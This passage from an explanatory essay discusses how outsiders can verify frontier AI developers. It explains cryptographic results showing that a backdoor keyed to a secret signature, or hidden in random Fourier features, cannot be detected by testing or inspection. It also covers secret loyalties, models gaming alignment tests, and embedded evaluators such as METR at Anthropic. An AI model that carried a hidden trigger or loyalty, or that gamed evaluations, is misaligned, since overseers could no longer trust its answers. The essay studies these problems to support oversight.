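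This construction works with any model, provided secure signature schemes exist, but someone who could inspect the model might find the added check. The second result addresses inspection for a simpler kind of learning called random Fourier features, in which the trainer generates random waves and fits a model to combinations of them. A dishonest trainer can draw the waves from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, which serves as the key to the backdoor. Even someone with the finished weights and the training data cannot feasibly distinguish the model from an honest one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve, so it would help auditors if AI systems learned to solve them.

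The first result alone means that customers of a secret model cannot rule out a backdoor, however many test questions they ask. If the chief executive held the signing key, the executive and a legislator could use the same weights and get a valid proof for every answer, but still have different capabilities.

The theorem's second result does not extend to large language models, and neither result shows how often anyone plants a backdoor. The theorem also does not cover a loyalty that works without a trigger. A model that regularly gave its developer's rivals slightly worse advice would behave differently on ordinary questions, so a large enough test could in principle detect it.

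The theorem also does not rule out catching a backdoor in use. If the executive sent a triggering request and the company kept a secure log, an investigator could later replay that request and see the strange answer. An auditor could block the second construction by supplying the random numbers for training and verifying that the developer used them. For a frontier model, that would mean verifying an entire training run, which involves far more computation than a single answer.

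### What evaluators inside a company can see

People who work inside a company can see models, records and decisions that its customers cannot. In September, Amodei (2026) gave a reason to let outsiders see them too when he conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic still chose what to put in its own long reports on risk. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

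On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR staff equipment, office space and access to its internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can require some redactions.

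Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large assessment under this kind of access. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test results, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

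METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's index of test scores, gave a factor of 1.9, but the same analysis across all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. A proof about Claude's public answers could not have supported even a rough estimate of this kind.

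*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Outside readers therefore knew that evidence was missing but could not judge how well it supported METR's conclusions.

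Access to the unredacted documents also matters because they can express more uncertainty than the public statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. In the private version of the report, it considered an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

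| Claim | What current proofs and attestation can show | What embedded evaluators can show |
|---|---|---|
| A particular answer came from the committed model | Strong evidence | Evidence from spot checks |
| The company has a stronger unreleased model | Evidence only if the company reveals it | Strong evidence if they can use or test it |
| Internal progress has accelerated | Nothing | An estimate from internal data |
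| The company kept a waiting period | Evidence about the machines it attests | Evidence from logs and interviews |
| No undisclosed model exists | Nothing | Weak evidence, if broad access reveals none |
| The model has no secret loyalty | Nothing | Weak evidence from training records and tests |

Embedded evaluators can therefore support several claims that no current proof can, but the public has to trust their judgement and independence. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Amodei had nevertheless said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had called for "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees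 watch the evaluators, which could make other staff less willing to speak frankly.

Evaluators can also depend on the provider for money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Access is also voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. The value of an evaluation depends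 heavily on whether evaluators can choose where to look, because someone who may examine only one model or one risk has no reason to come across a project elsewhere in the company.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. These problems apply less to questions about which models exist or how much computing power they use, because those questions have definite answers even when the company keeps them secret.

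A company could still hide a project from evaluators if few enough people knew about it. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. If fifty people know about a secret model and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. With five people, it is less than 10 per cent. As AI takes over more of a company's research, fewer employees may need to know about such a project.

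Evaluators could make concealment harder by comparing the company's register of jobs with its chip deliveries and electricity bills. This rough form of compute accounting would need no new hardware. METR has already examined Anthropic's internal data on training computation, but reviewing figures that the company supplies is not the same as reconciling them with outside records. Anthropic regards information about its computing power as commercially sensitive, so the public might learn only that the records matched, and would have to trust the evaluators on that.
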